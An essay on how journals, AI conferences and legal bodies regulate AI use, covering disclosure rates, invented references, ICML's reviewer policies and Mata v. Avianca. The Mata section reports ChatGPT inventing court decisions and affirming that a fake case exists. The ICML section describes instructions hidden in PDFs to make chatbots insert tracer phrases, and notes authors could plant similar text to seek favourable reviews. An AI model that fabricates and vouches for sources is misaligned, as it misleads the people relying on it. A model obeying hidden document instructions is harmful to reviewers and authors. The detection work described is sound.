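In April 2024 BMJ Group, a medical publisher, began requiring every submitting author to say whether they had used AI. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,114 research manuscripts sent to 49 journals between April and November of that year. For 1,431 of them, or 5.7%, the author declared AI use. Most of these authors had used a chatbot, and 87% had used AI to improve their writing, according to a summary by Enago, an editing company.

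That is about thirteen times the rate He and Bu found for early 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable, because theirs counts statements in published papers from every field, while this one counts answers about any use of AI in medical submissions, many of which the journals would go on to reject. Still, the question probably explains much of the difference. Even an author who has never read the policy has to fill in a compulsory box. An author who used AI might forget to say so in the acknowledgements, but would have to make a false statement to tick "no". Authors may also feel less exposed giving an answer that goes to the editor first than disclosing AI use in print.

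BMJ Group received far fewer declarations of AI use than expected from earlier surveys, in which between 28% and 76% of researchers said they used AI to prepare manuscripts. Even at 28%, it would have received about 7,000 declarations, five times as many as it did. Some of the gap is not due to dishonesty, since a researcher who used AI for one paper in three would say yes in a survey and truthfully say no on two forms out of three.

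The 13 journals of the JAMA Network, which belongs to the American Medical Association, had been asking authors about AI use since August 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts up to May 2025, and that the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. It later reached about 6%. Roy Perlis, an editor at the network, told MedPage Today (2026) that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that editors had to trust authors. The form records only what authors are willing to disclose, whereas inspectors at the *Journal of Cell Biology* examined the image file.

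### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits papers for authors whose first language is not English, has trained more than 30,000 researchers to use AI, and he often asks them whether they report it. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, he wrote that the main reason they don't is fear that just one editor or reviewer who dislikes AI could recommend rejection. His evidence is anecdotal, and he sells help with writing, but his claim gets some support from his business, where more and more clients ask the company to remove the traces of AI from a text.

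Their fear has some basis. He and Bu cite an article by Schilke and Reimann (2025) whose subtitle is *How AI disclosure erodes trust*, and another by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) on a "social evaluation penalty" for people who use AI. Neither is about journal reviewers. Sending reviewers the same manuscript with and without a declaration would settle the matter for journals.

A preprint, *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, argues that publishers have regulated what authors must do but neglected how reviewers interpret disclosures, so authors will be punished for the honesty required of them. This is a complaint about fair procedure, which Tyler thought was the main reason people willingly obey rules. Journals could easily address it by telling authors whether disclosing AI use will affect the review, as Staiman recommends.

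Other authors are unsure what the rules cover. One young researcher told Staiman that he reports AI only when it does something he could not have done himself, a threshold he appears to have invented. Word processors and e-mail programs now include AI, and some people use it without noticing. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) drew a comment from a reader who dictates with voice-recognition software because of a disability and would resent having to declare it, though Elsevier exempts such tools.

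Staiman's last reason is that some authors know nobody checks. But he advises publishers against using AI detectors, because he considers them unreliable and because using them would suggest that AI help with writing is forbidden, when mostly it isn't.

Glynn compared not disclosing AI use to not disclosing a conflict of interest and said of it, "I would describe it as a lie." He wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing", which has no clear boundary. That would make the rule easier to understand but much harder to respect. If most authors use AI to tidy their prose, most would have to declare it, and readers would learn very little from a statement that appears on nearly every paper.

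The comparison with conflicts of interest is also limited, because using AI to correct a verb tense doesn't give readers a specific reason to doubt a result the way a payment from a drug company does.

### Responsibility, and the price of an invented reference

He and Bu defend the policies, although their title might seem to condemn them. They suggest that the purpose may have been to make clear that people answer for what they publish, and never to reduce the use of AI, which would be "neither practical nor necessary". This fits the texts of the policies well. On this reading, the number of declarations is the wrong way to judge the policies, which should lead authors to check what AI gives them.

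Invented citations are the obvious way to test whether journals' rules work, since checking them takes only time. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the rate of papers with fabricated references had risen more than twelvefold in a few years, according to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper. During those years, journals were telling authors that they were responsible for every word. The rise might have been larger without the rules, but they did not ensure that authors checked their references.

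Journals' rules did settle who was to blame for errors made with AI. In July 2026 PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain whose authors had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of database numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases, and AI had also drawn the article's figure, against the journal's rules. The authors could not blame Copilot, but readers had by then relied on the commentary for nine months. The Intellectual (2026), a Chinese science magazine, described this and similar cases, including one in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* whose sole author was an American high school student.

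In 2026 publishers and preprint servers moved towards penalties. In May arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. It acts only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. Banned authors may then have to submit work that has already passed peer review elsewhere. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that three such papers would typically restore normal access. He described the ban as enforcement of old standards rather than a new rule.

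Scale makes enforcement difficult. Zhao and colleagues estimated that papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025 contained nearly 150,000 invented references, and thousands of such manuscripts may reach arXiv each year. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, a research-integrity specialist at Northwestern University, asked whether arXiv's staff could judge every case and hear the appeals. He warned that authors will have little reason to change if staff pursue only a few cases. Tyler's evidence on punishment is consistent with this warning.

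Journals have an advantage over arXiv because they see fewer papers and can reject them for many reasons. *The Lancet* family checks references against databases when a paper arrives, and it will reject even an accepted paper if it finds invented citations. Its head of research integrity, Sabine Kleinert, said that the tools still miss some convincing fakes. A spokesperson for the *Science* journals said the journals also use automated checks and had found no invented references in anything they had published.

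This is the older approach of checking the work for faults, whatever tool produced them. The disclosure rules failed because they depended on knowing whether AI had been used, but an editor can find that a cited work does not exist without knowing whether AI wrote the bibliography.

Penalties for hallucinated references may also be arriving as the problem recedes. At the end of November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) read "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". If that proves true, better models and automatic checks will deserve at least as much credit as the penalties, which are only months old.

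Some journals already define fabricated references more broadly. According to The Paper (2026), a Shanghai news site, the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* announced in October 2026 that it would retract papers with fabricated references and refuse all their authors' work for three to five years, or permanently. Its definition includes real references that do not support the claim, and long lists of works that the authors never read. A database can confirm that a cited paper exists, but an editor or reviewer has to read the paper to catch these problems.

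## Conferences and AI in peer review

Journals leave most of that reading to peer reviewers, experts in the same field who advise the editor on whether to publish a paper. Reviewers are usually unpaid, and many now use AI too. Computer scientists faced this problem first because they publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers and are often as prestigious as journals.

These conferences have grown very fast. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. (LLM stands for large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) AAAI, another AI conference, needed a committee of 28,000 people for the nearly 29,000 papers it received for 2026, as Verma (2026) reported in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

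No conference can find that many volunteers, so authors have to help. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for every paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers must serve in some role. The work is also rushed. In 2026 the deadline for full papers was 28 January and the organisers announced decisions on 30 April. One area chair, who supervised the reviewers of 16 papers, wrote in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* about having to find the time on weekends.

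A chatbot saves a reviewer time, but manuscripts under review are confidential. A reviewer who pastes one into a public chatbot gives somebody else's unpublished work to the company that runs it.

### How much reviewers use AI

In 2024 researchers led by Weixin Liang estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at several major computer science conferences. Like He and Bu, they estimated a share for a whole body of text and did not judge individual reviews.

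Later figures are higher, but some come from interested parties. Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The website AI Productivity mentions a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which more than half of researchers admitted to using AI in peer review. These figures don't form a trend, because one measures a share of text, another a share of reviews and another a share of people.

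In an anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran after ICML 2026, 50.5% of the 1,311 reviewers who responded said they had used AI. Most of them had used it to polish their own text or to help them understand the paper. Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers took part, and they were more likely than average to have won an award for their reviews.

A conference can't safely punish people based on a detector's result. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often mistook human-written reviews polished with AI for AI-written ones. Even a low error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations at a large conference.

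### Two rules at one conference

ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its programme chairs, who run paper selection, surveyed past reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the 74 who answered the second survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. The chairs wrote two rules because any single rule would alienate a large group of volunteers.

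ICML's conservative policy banned AI at every stage of reviewing. Its permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but they had to judge the paper themselves and could not ask AI for a summary.

Authors could require the ban for their own paper, and did so for 29% of papers. Any of those papers' authors who also reviewed had to be willing to do so without AI. Of the reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and half would accept either. The chairs assigned the ban only to reviewers who had asked for it or would accept either policy, except for 486 late recruits, who all had to follow it.

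*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chairs then caught reviewers who broke the ban. For each paper, the chairs drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any chatbot to include both in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file and pasted the chatbot's answer into the form, the phrases would appear in the review. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had spotted the instruction and was commenting on it. The chairs calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of any false match among the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban.

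They caught 506 reviewers who had used AI in a total of 795 reviews, and deleted those reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, for which 398 of these people were the nominated reviewers. They expelled 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

### Why the chairs could punish reviewers

A journal editor who catches a reviewer using AI can stop inviting that person, but this is little punishment for someone doing unpaid work. Most of ICML's reviewers had submitted their own papers to the same conference. The other 108 people the chairs caught were not the nominated reviewers of any active paper, so no paper was rejected because of them.

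Prior consent made the penalty easier to defend. ICML had warned that it might reject the papers of reviewers who broke their assigned policy, and most reviewers under the ban had said they would accept the ban. Reviewers who needed AI could have chosen the permissive policy. The evidence was also much stronger than a detector's score, because a reviewer was very unlikely to have written both phrases by chance. Agarwal and colleagues thanked the reviewers who wrote to accept responsibility but didn't report how many objected.

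Anyone who knew about the trap could avoid it, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The chairs admitted that it might catch only the most careless users. Several reviewers in the later survey praised the idea but called it "already obsolete". In that survey, which excluded the people already caught, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI. If that rate held for everyone under the ban who had not been caught, the chairs caught about one offender in six. Authors could use the same trick to request a favourable review.

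The penalty is harder to defend when it falls on co-authors who broke no rule. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets the chairs reject every paper by a reviewer who neglects their duties, whatever its merit. A doctoral student could lose months because a colleague neglected a review. In the chairs' defence, a paper's authors benefit from other people's reviews and nominate someone to review in return. But reviewing is confidential, so they cannot check that person's work. The chairs could have spared the co-authors by barring the offender from submitting the following year, though this would have deterred only people who planned to come back.

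### What the ban changed

ICML also ran an experiment on its rules, which professional bodies rarely do. Among reviewers who would accept either policy, the chairs randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues, who include all four programme chairs, then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram's detector. It classed 48.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those written under the permissive policy.

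This is much better evidence than He and Bu had for journals, because reviewers were assigned their rule at random. The detector makes mistakes, but it would make them in both groups, so they can't easily explain the gap. The ban changed what some reviewers did, but many ignored it, about half by the detector's estimate and less than a quarter by the survey's.

Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% also admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as drafting part of the review. They often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. For example, the policy did not mention checking a paper's technical correctness, and 40.7% had used AI for that.

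ICML barred area chairs from using generative AI in their work "in any form", but the rule existed almost entirely on paper. Kim and colleagues wrote that area chairs had received no specific guidance, and 75 of the 160 in the survey had used generative AI.

The ban had almost no effect on acceptance rates. The chairs randomly chose 1,686 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and put them under the ban. They accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy, and the average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

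These averages could still hide harm. If AI had led reviewers to accept some bad papers and reject an equal number of good ones, the acceptance rate would have stayed the same. Finding such errors would require experts to check the reviews against the papers. The study's closest substitute is the area chairs' ratings of the reviews, which slightly favoured the permissive policy in one comparison and showed no difference in the other.

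Many survey respondents wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews instead of policing their use of AI. ICLR moved in that direction for 2026, allowing reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and holding them responsible for any false statements it produced.

### An AI that comments on reviews

ICLR had already tried supplying reviewers with AI itself, at its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which linked five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model. An hour after a reviewer posted a review, the system sent private comments on vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions that the submission already answered. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model, the system pointed to a table with those results. Reviewers could ignore the comments,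 and the system could not change a review or a score.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive comments. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments and 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. The comparison slightly favours the system, because the 26.6% leaves out 2,692 reviews that the system judged good enough already. Even if nobody revised any of the reviews left out, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22%, more than twice the control group's rate.

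The evidence on quality is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result doesn't apply to reviews in general. Revised reviews were about 80 words longer, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful content. The system did not significantly change acceptance rates.

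This check costs about 50 cents a review and doesn't require the conference to find out who used AI. But it doesn't stop reviewers from handing their judgement over to a chatbot, which can easily write a specific, polite review. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, is now testing AI help during reviewing. Its 2026 experiment randomly assigns volunteers to review without AI, with an open-ended chatbot or with a more structured one.

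### Five papers and a video

AI has also made papers easier to write, which adds to reviewers' load. The committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, noted that people can now generate papers on important open problems without understanding them. In explaining its rules for 2027, the committee worried that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly, and more mediocre ones from people who don't know the field's standards. It also wanted to avoid talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

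The committee's 99 members debated the problem and voted for a set of rules that they call experiments. STOC limits each author to five submissions, which must carry the authors' names and be public before the deadline. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use, as most journals require. Reviewers may also use AI if the authors consent. Because submissions are public, reviewers can give them to a chatbot without breaching confidentiality. Naming the authors puts their reputations at stake and helps the committee avoid reviewers with conflicts of interest. It may also give famous authors an advantage that anonymous review would prevent.

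The most unusual rule, from STOC, requires an author to appear on screen and explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video resembles an oral examination, except that nobody can ask the speaker questions. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, and a determined author could learn a script written by AI. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but the workload would be manageable. If the 99 committee members divided the videos so that one member watched each, they would spend six to eight hours apiece.

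STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list had 1,665 in early November 2026, so submissions doubled despite the rules, though nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, but their deadlines were earlier and AI was improving quickly, which limits the comparison. STOC's list predates the 16 November video deadline, so some papers may since have dropped out.

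The limit of five probably restrains a few very productive authors, but it can't stop more people from submitting. For 2027, ICLR limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they had never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. ICLR still received 60,000 papers, up from 20,000 the year before, according to STOC's committee.

Language-processing conferences have instead tied submissions to the supply of reviewers. They share a reviewing service, which received about 17,000 papers in May 2026. Authors with no available publication record submitted 38% of them, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026). Since October, each paper must come with a qualified reviewer or chair, or enter a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity. This controls the workload directly, but it disadvantages newcomers who have no experienced colleague.

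STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. Even then, it will be hard to tell whether the videos exposed authors who did not understand their papers, unless reviewers record their opinion of each paper before and after watching its video.

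## Lawyers and e-mail

American lawyers who began using e-mail in the 1990s worried about confidentiality, much as conferences now do when reviewers use chatbots. Bar associations argued over the issue for more than four years.

A lawyer must keep secret almost everything she learns while representing a client. Rule 1.6 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) drafts and most states adopt in some form, forbids her to reveal it without the client's consent, except in a few cases, such as to prevent a death. She can break the rule through carelessness as well as deliberately. Attorney-client privilege, a separate rule of evidence, prevents a court from forcing the lawyer or the client to disclose their confidential communications. A client can also lose this privilege through carelessness. Masur (1999) noted in *Safety in Numbers* that courts had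 found people lost it by leaving papers in a public hallway or on a table in somebody else's hotel room.

An ordinary e-mail seemed exposed because it crossed the Internet as plain text, through computers belonging to strangers, and many writers compared it to a postcard. Harris (1999), in *E-mail Privacy*, pointed out that the people who ran those computers could lawfully look at messages to keep the system working, and had no envelope to open.

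### The strict opinions

The South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 94-27*, issued in January 1995, answered a lawyer with a physical disability who wanted to run a law office entirely online. The ethics committee found no authority on this and drew on three opinions about mobile phones. Because an online service's staff could read everything on it, the committee concluded that advising a client there "may violate" Rule 1.6 unless the lawyer could be certain of confidentiality or the client expressly waived it. The opinion did not require encryption, although other committees later said it did. The committee could not discipline anyone.

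Iowa went further. The state supreme court's ethics board required lawyers to encrypt sensitive material, and opponents asked it to drop the requirement, arguing that the Internet was no riskier than a telephone call or a courier. The board refused in August 1996, writing, "The question is whether it is risky, and how risky" (quoted in Hricik and Falkingham, 2005, *Lawyers Still Worry Too Much About Transmitting E-Mail Over the Internet*). It did relax the rule slightly, allowing lawyers to send sensitive material if the client had accepted the risk in writing or if the material was protected by encryption, passwords or something equivalent.

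The Iowa board asked how dangerous e-mail was, while its opponents asked whether it was more dangerous than the methods lawyers already used. The board's question is the more natural one for a client with a secret to protect. But a lawyer who applied the same test to the telephone would need written consent for calls too, since an operator can listen in. The opponents' comparison avoids this absurd result by assuming that the older methods were safe enough.

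### Why the strict rules fell

The comparison prevailed within a year. In May 1997 the Illinois State Bar Association approved unencrypted e-mail for all but extraordinarily sensitive matters. The Vermont Bar Association's *Advisory Ethics Opinion 97-05* (1997) adopted the Illinois reasoning and noted that a legal malpractice insurer also considered encryption mostly unnecessary. Iowa relaxed its rule again that year, letting lawyer and client agree on the protection they wanted.

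South Carolina reversed its position in June 1997 at the request of the bar's technology committee. In *Ethics Advisory Opinion 97-08* (1997), the South Carolina Bar's ethics committee explained that "the use of e-mail has become commonplace" and that improvements in technology and changes in the law now made it reasonable to expect privacy. Masur found this unconvincing. The only legal change the committee cited was a 1994 amendment, which Congress had passed before the first opinion came out, and the committee described no technical improvement. That leaves the popularity of e-mail as the reason for the reversal. Collingridge would have recognised the pattern, since within two and a half years the practice had become common enough to be a reason for permitting it.

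Clients had pushed lawyers towards e-mail too. In 1997 Bill Gates said of law firms without it, "We won't deal with them unless we have that kind of access," according to Colorado Legal Ethics' *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance* (2017), a post by the lawyer Charles Luce. Large companies could have afforded encryption, but a rule requiring it might have shut out poorer clients. Krakaur argued in *Treat E-Mail Like Other Communications* (1998) that some of them could reach a lawyer by e-mail only from a public library, and that legal aid offices struggled to buy basic equipment. He made his living advising lawyers on using the Internet, so he had an interest in the outcome, but his point about cost is a good one.

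### The reasoning of Formal Opinion 99-413

By the time the ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 99-413 in March 1999, bars in at least eight states and the District of Columbia had approved lawyers' use of ordinary e-mail. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Ethics* (2000) explains how the ABA committee reached the same conclusion.

The committee read Rule 1.6 as requiring a lawyer to choose a means of communication that offers a reasonable expectation of privacy, though not a guarantee of it. It then considered the risks of the means lawyers already used. Couriers reserve the right to open packages, people can tap telephones, and secretaries see faxes meant for somebody else. Since everyone accepted these risks, the committee reasoned that a new medium with similar risks should be acceptable too.

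The committee then compared e-mail with these older media. A message sent by modem straight to another computer travels over a telephone line, like a fax, and takes more skill to tap than a telephone conversation. A message inside a firm's network may go to the wrong colleague, as a fax may. Messages on a commercial service or the Internet are more exposed, because the operators or a hacker could read them. But the committee thought intercepting them was harder than tapping a telephone, especially because the Internet usually splits a message into packets. Federal law also made interception a crime and limited what operators could do with the messages they saw.

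The committee concluded that lawyers could reasonably expect privacy in every form of e-mail. It kept an exception for highly sensitive information, about which a lawyer should consult the client and follow the client's instructions.

Masur, who had worked in computing for eight years before law school, attacked the technical step. The committee had supported its technical statements with law journal articles, and it had cited no source for its claim that each message takes a "random" route. He asked how any message would arrive if that were so. Routers choose what they calculate to be an efficient path. Even Hricik and Falkingham, who defended the ABA's conclusion, conceded that every message passes through the sender's and the recipient's own connections to the Internet. Somebody who wanted a particular lawyer's e-mail would watch those connections, and splitting messages into packets would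 offer little protection. The legal step is also weak, because making something a crime does not remove the need to guard against it, just as lawyers still lock their offices although burglary is illegal.

The best argument for the conclusion was practical. Hricik and Falkingham reported in 2005 that they knew of no case in which anyone had intercepted a lawyer's e-mail to a client in transit, and that the major insurers had received no claim over one. They suggested that thieves would rather have credit card numbers. This is useful evidence, but clients would seldom find out that someone had copied their e-mail. It was also not an independent check on the opinion, since the ABA and several states had relied on Hricik's earlier articles.

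### From a yes to a set of questions

In 2012 the ABA amended a comment to its rule on competence, adding that lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Comments explain the rules and do not create obligations, so the amendment extended the existing duty of competence to technology. According to LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, at least 21 states had adopted the comment by the end of 2015. The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico did not adopt it until 2025.

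Some courts and bars thought the ABA's duty asked too much or was unnecessary. According to New Hampshire's version, quoted by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, the ABA's wording could demand more time and resources than many lawyers have. An article on the website Xira reports that New Jersey's supreme court declined to adopt the duty in April 2025. Colorado adopted it in 2016, and its supreme court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) added that relying on technology does not diminish a lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgment.

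The ABA returned to e-mail in May 2017 with Formal Opinion 477, which it revised eight days later as 477R. Ordinary e-mail remained acceptable in general, but a lawyer now had to decide case by case whether a message needed more protection. The factors come from a comment to Rule 1.6:

- how sensitive the information is
- how likely disclosure is without extra safeguards
- what the safeguards would cost
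- how difficult they would be to put in place
- how far they would interfere with representing the client

A lawyer whose client is buying a house can confirm Friday's appointment by ordinary e-mail, because the message reveals little. A message about where to send several hundred thousand dollars is much more sensitive, and criminals look for such payments. Above the Law's *When It Comes to Cybersecurity, Solos Need Best Practices, Not Ethics* (2017) mentions a lawyer who wired about that much to a fake account instead of the seller's. A secure web portal is cheap, but the sale could be delayed if the client loses the password on the day of the purchase. A telephone call to a number the lawyer already has is probably the best choice, because it costs almost nothing and doesn't disrupt the purchase. It also guards against forged instructions, which encryption alone may not.

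Opinion 477R changed less than Above the Law suggested when it called the opinion a sharp departure from 99-413, the 1999 opinion, which already had an exception for highly sensitive information. But in 1999 a lawyer could use e-mail without much thought unless something about the case was unusual, while under 477R she is expected to think about it routinely. The ABA later took the same approach to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512.

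General standards have lasted better than specific ones. In 1992, before most lawyers were online, the Colorado Bar Association advised them in an opinion to take reasonable care whatever the medium. When a subcommittee set out to update the opinion in 2017, its references to modems and cordless telephones were out of date, but Colorado Legal Ethics reported that the subcommittee had decided to keep the conclusion. Such a standard is hard to break, which is partly why people seldom object to it.

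### Did lawyers become more careful?

Iowa and Illinois had opposite rules for part of 1997, so a survey of lawyers in both states might have shown whether the stricter rule led any of them to encrypt their e-mail. The South Carolina and Vermont committees cited no figures on what lawyers did.

Later surveys don't show whether 477R changed how lawyers protect e-mail. In the ABA's 2020 technology survey, three years after the opinion, only about four in ten responding lawyers used e-mail encryption, though the opinion never required all lawyers to encrypt. Even a large increase would be hard to attribute to the opinion, because by 2017 the big e-mail providers were automatically encrypting most messages between their servers. This made lawyers' messages safer in transit, while the danger shifted to ransomware and forged payment instructions.

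Disciplinary cases also provide little evidence of how well lawyers protect their e-mail, because clients rarely know enough about it to complain. James Oliver of Oklahoma, one of the few American lawyers disciplined over technology, made mistakes that a court could see. A bankruptcy court barred him after he repeatedly failed to file documents electronically in the proper form, and the state's supreme court publicly censured him in 2016. Oklahoma adopted the technology comment only that September, so the older duty of competence was enough to discipline him.

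### Predictive coding

A judge could see much more of how lawyers used predictive coding, software that sorts documents for disclosure. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds. Lawyers used to find them by searching for keywords and reading the results. With predictive coding, they mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from those examples to rank the rest.

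In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), women suing an advertising group for sex discrimination wanted evidence from about three million electronic documents. Both sides had accepted the software in principle but disagreed about how to use it. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved a procedure in which lawyers would read a random sample of documents, train the software over several rounds and then read a random sample of those it had rejected. Each sample contained 2,399 documents. That is the number needed to estimate a proportion to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

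1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401

and a small correction for the size of the collection brings this down to 2,399.

Even with sampling, many relevant documents can be missed. If 24 of the rejected documents in the final sample turned out to be relevant, that would be only 1%, but 1% of nearly three million is almost 30,000 documents. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents the software found. The defendants had proposed handing over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, but Peck refused to set a limit before anyone had seen the results.

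He had some evidence that people would do no better. In a 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, two teams using computer assistance found 77% of the relevant documents on average, while human reviewers found 59%.

The women objected to the order and asked Peck to step down from the case, arguing that his public support for the software showed bias. He refused, and the district judge upheld his order. By 2015 Peck considered it settled law that courts would let a party use the software if it wanted to. The following year he declined to make New York City use the software instead of the keyword searches it preferred, although he thought the software would probably work better.

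## Bar associations, courts and invented citations

Predictive coding came before the courts openly, with one side proposing it, the other objecting and a judge setting the terms. But lawyers began using generative AI for research without telling anyone. In the first famous case, a law firm took twelve weeks to admit that the invented citations it had filed came from ChatGPT.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

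Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what followed in a sanctions order of 22 June 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*.

Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about thirty years' experience, all of it in state courts. Avianca moved the case to a federal court where Schwartz could not appear, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers while Schwartz kept doing the work. In January 2023 the airline asked Castel to dismiss the claim, because a treaty called the Montreal Convention gives passengers only two years to sue. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

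He first asked the chatbot to argue his side, and it replied with general statements about the law. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and the chatbot, Castel wrote, "complied by making them up". LoDuca read the resulting document for style but looked up none of the cases, and he signed it under penalty of perjury on 1 March.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it, but he kept quiet. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. He then signed an affidavit, prepared by Schwartz, that included text from all but one of the decisions.

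*Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. One of the three judges named in it sat on a different appeals court. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist". He did not admit using the chatbot until 25 May, after Castel had threatened sanctions. The lawyers eventually acknowledged that ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm also mistakenly cited three of the fake cases in a brief, but soon caught and corrected the error themselves.

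Castel applied an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under it, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but the lawyer still had to check what it produced. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and made them write to Mata and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

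The cover-up mattered more to the sanctions than the invented citations did. Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, and in New York's federal courts a judge who does so must find bad faith before imposing them. He found it in LoDuca's signing of papers without any inquiry and in the false and shifting statements that followed. If the lawyers had confessed soon after Avianca's brief, he wrote, "the record now would look quite different".

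On the same day, Castel dismissed Mata's claim as too late. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, notes that the appeals court above Castel had never decided whether bankruptcy can pause the Montreal Convention's time limit for suing. Mata therefore had a real argument, though perhaps a losing one, that his lawyers never properly made.

### Old duties applied to a new tool

Bar associations responded much as Castel had, by extending existing duties. The Florida Bar published a draft opinion and asked members to comment, according to *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1*, a notice in Florida Bar News. It received about a dozen comments, and its board of governors approved the opinion unanimously in January 2024, according to LawNext's *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion OKs Lawyers' Use of Generative AI* (2024). So few comments could mean that lawyers accepted the opinion or that they paid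 it little attention.

*Florida Bar Ethics Opinion 24-1* (2024) permits lawyers to use generative AI, subject to four sets of duties. A lawyer must find out whether a program keeps, shares or learns from what she types into it. She must verify its work, may not bill improperly for it, and must follow the usual limits on advertising, so a chatbot on her website must tell visitors that it is not a lawyer. The opinion is advisory, and Rumberger's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a statement that it is not a basis for action by the bar's grievance committees. A lawyer who leaks a client's secrets to a chatbot would still violate the underlying confidentiality rule.

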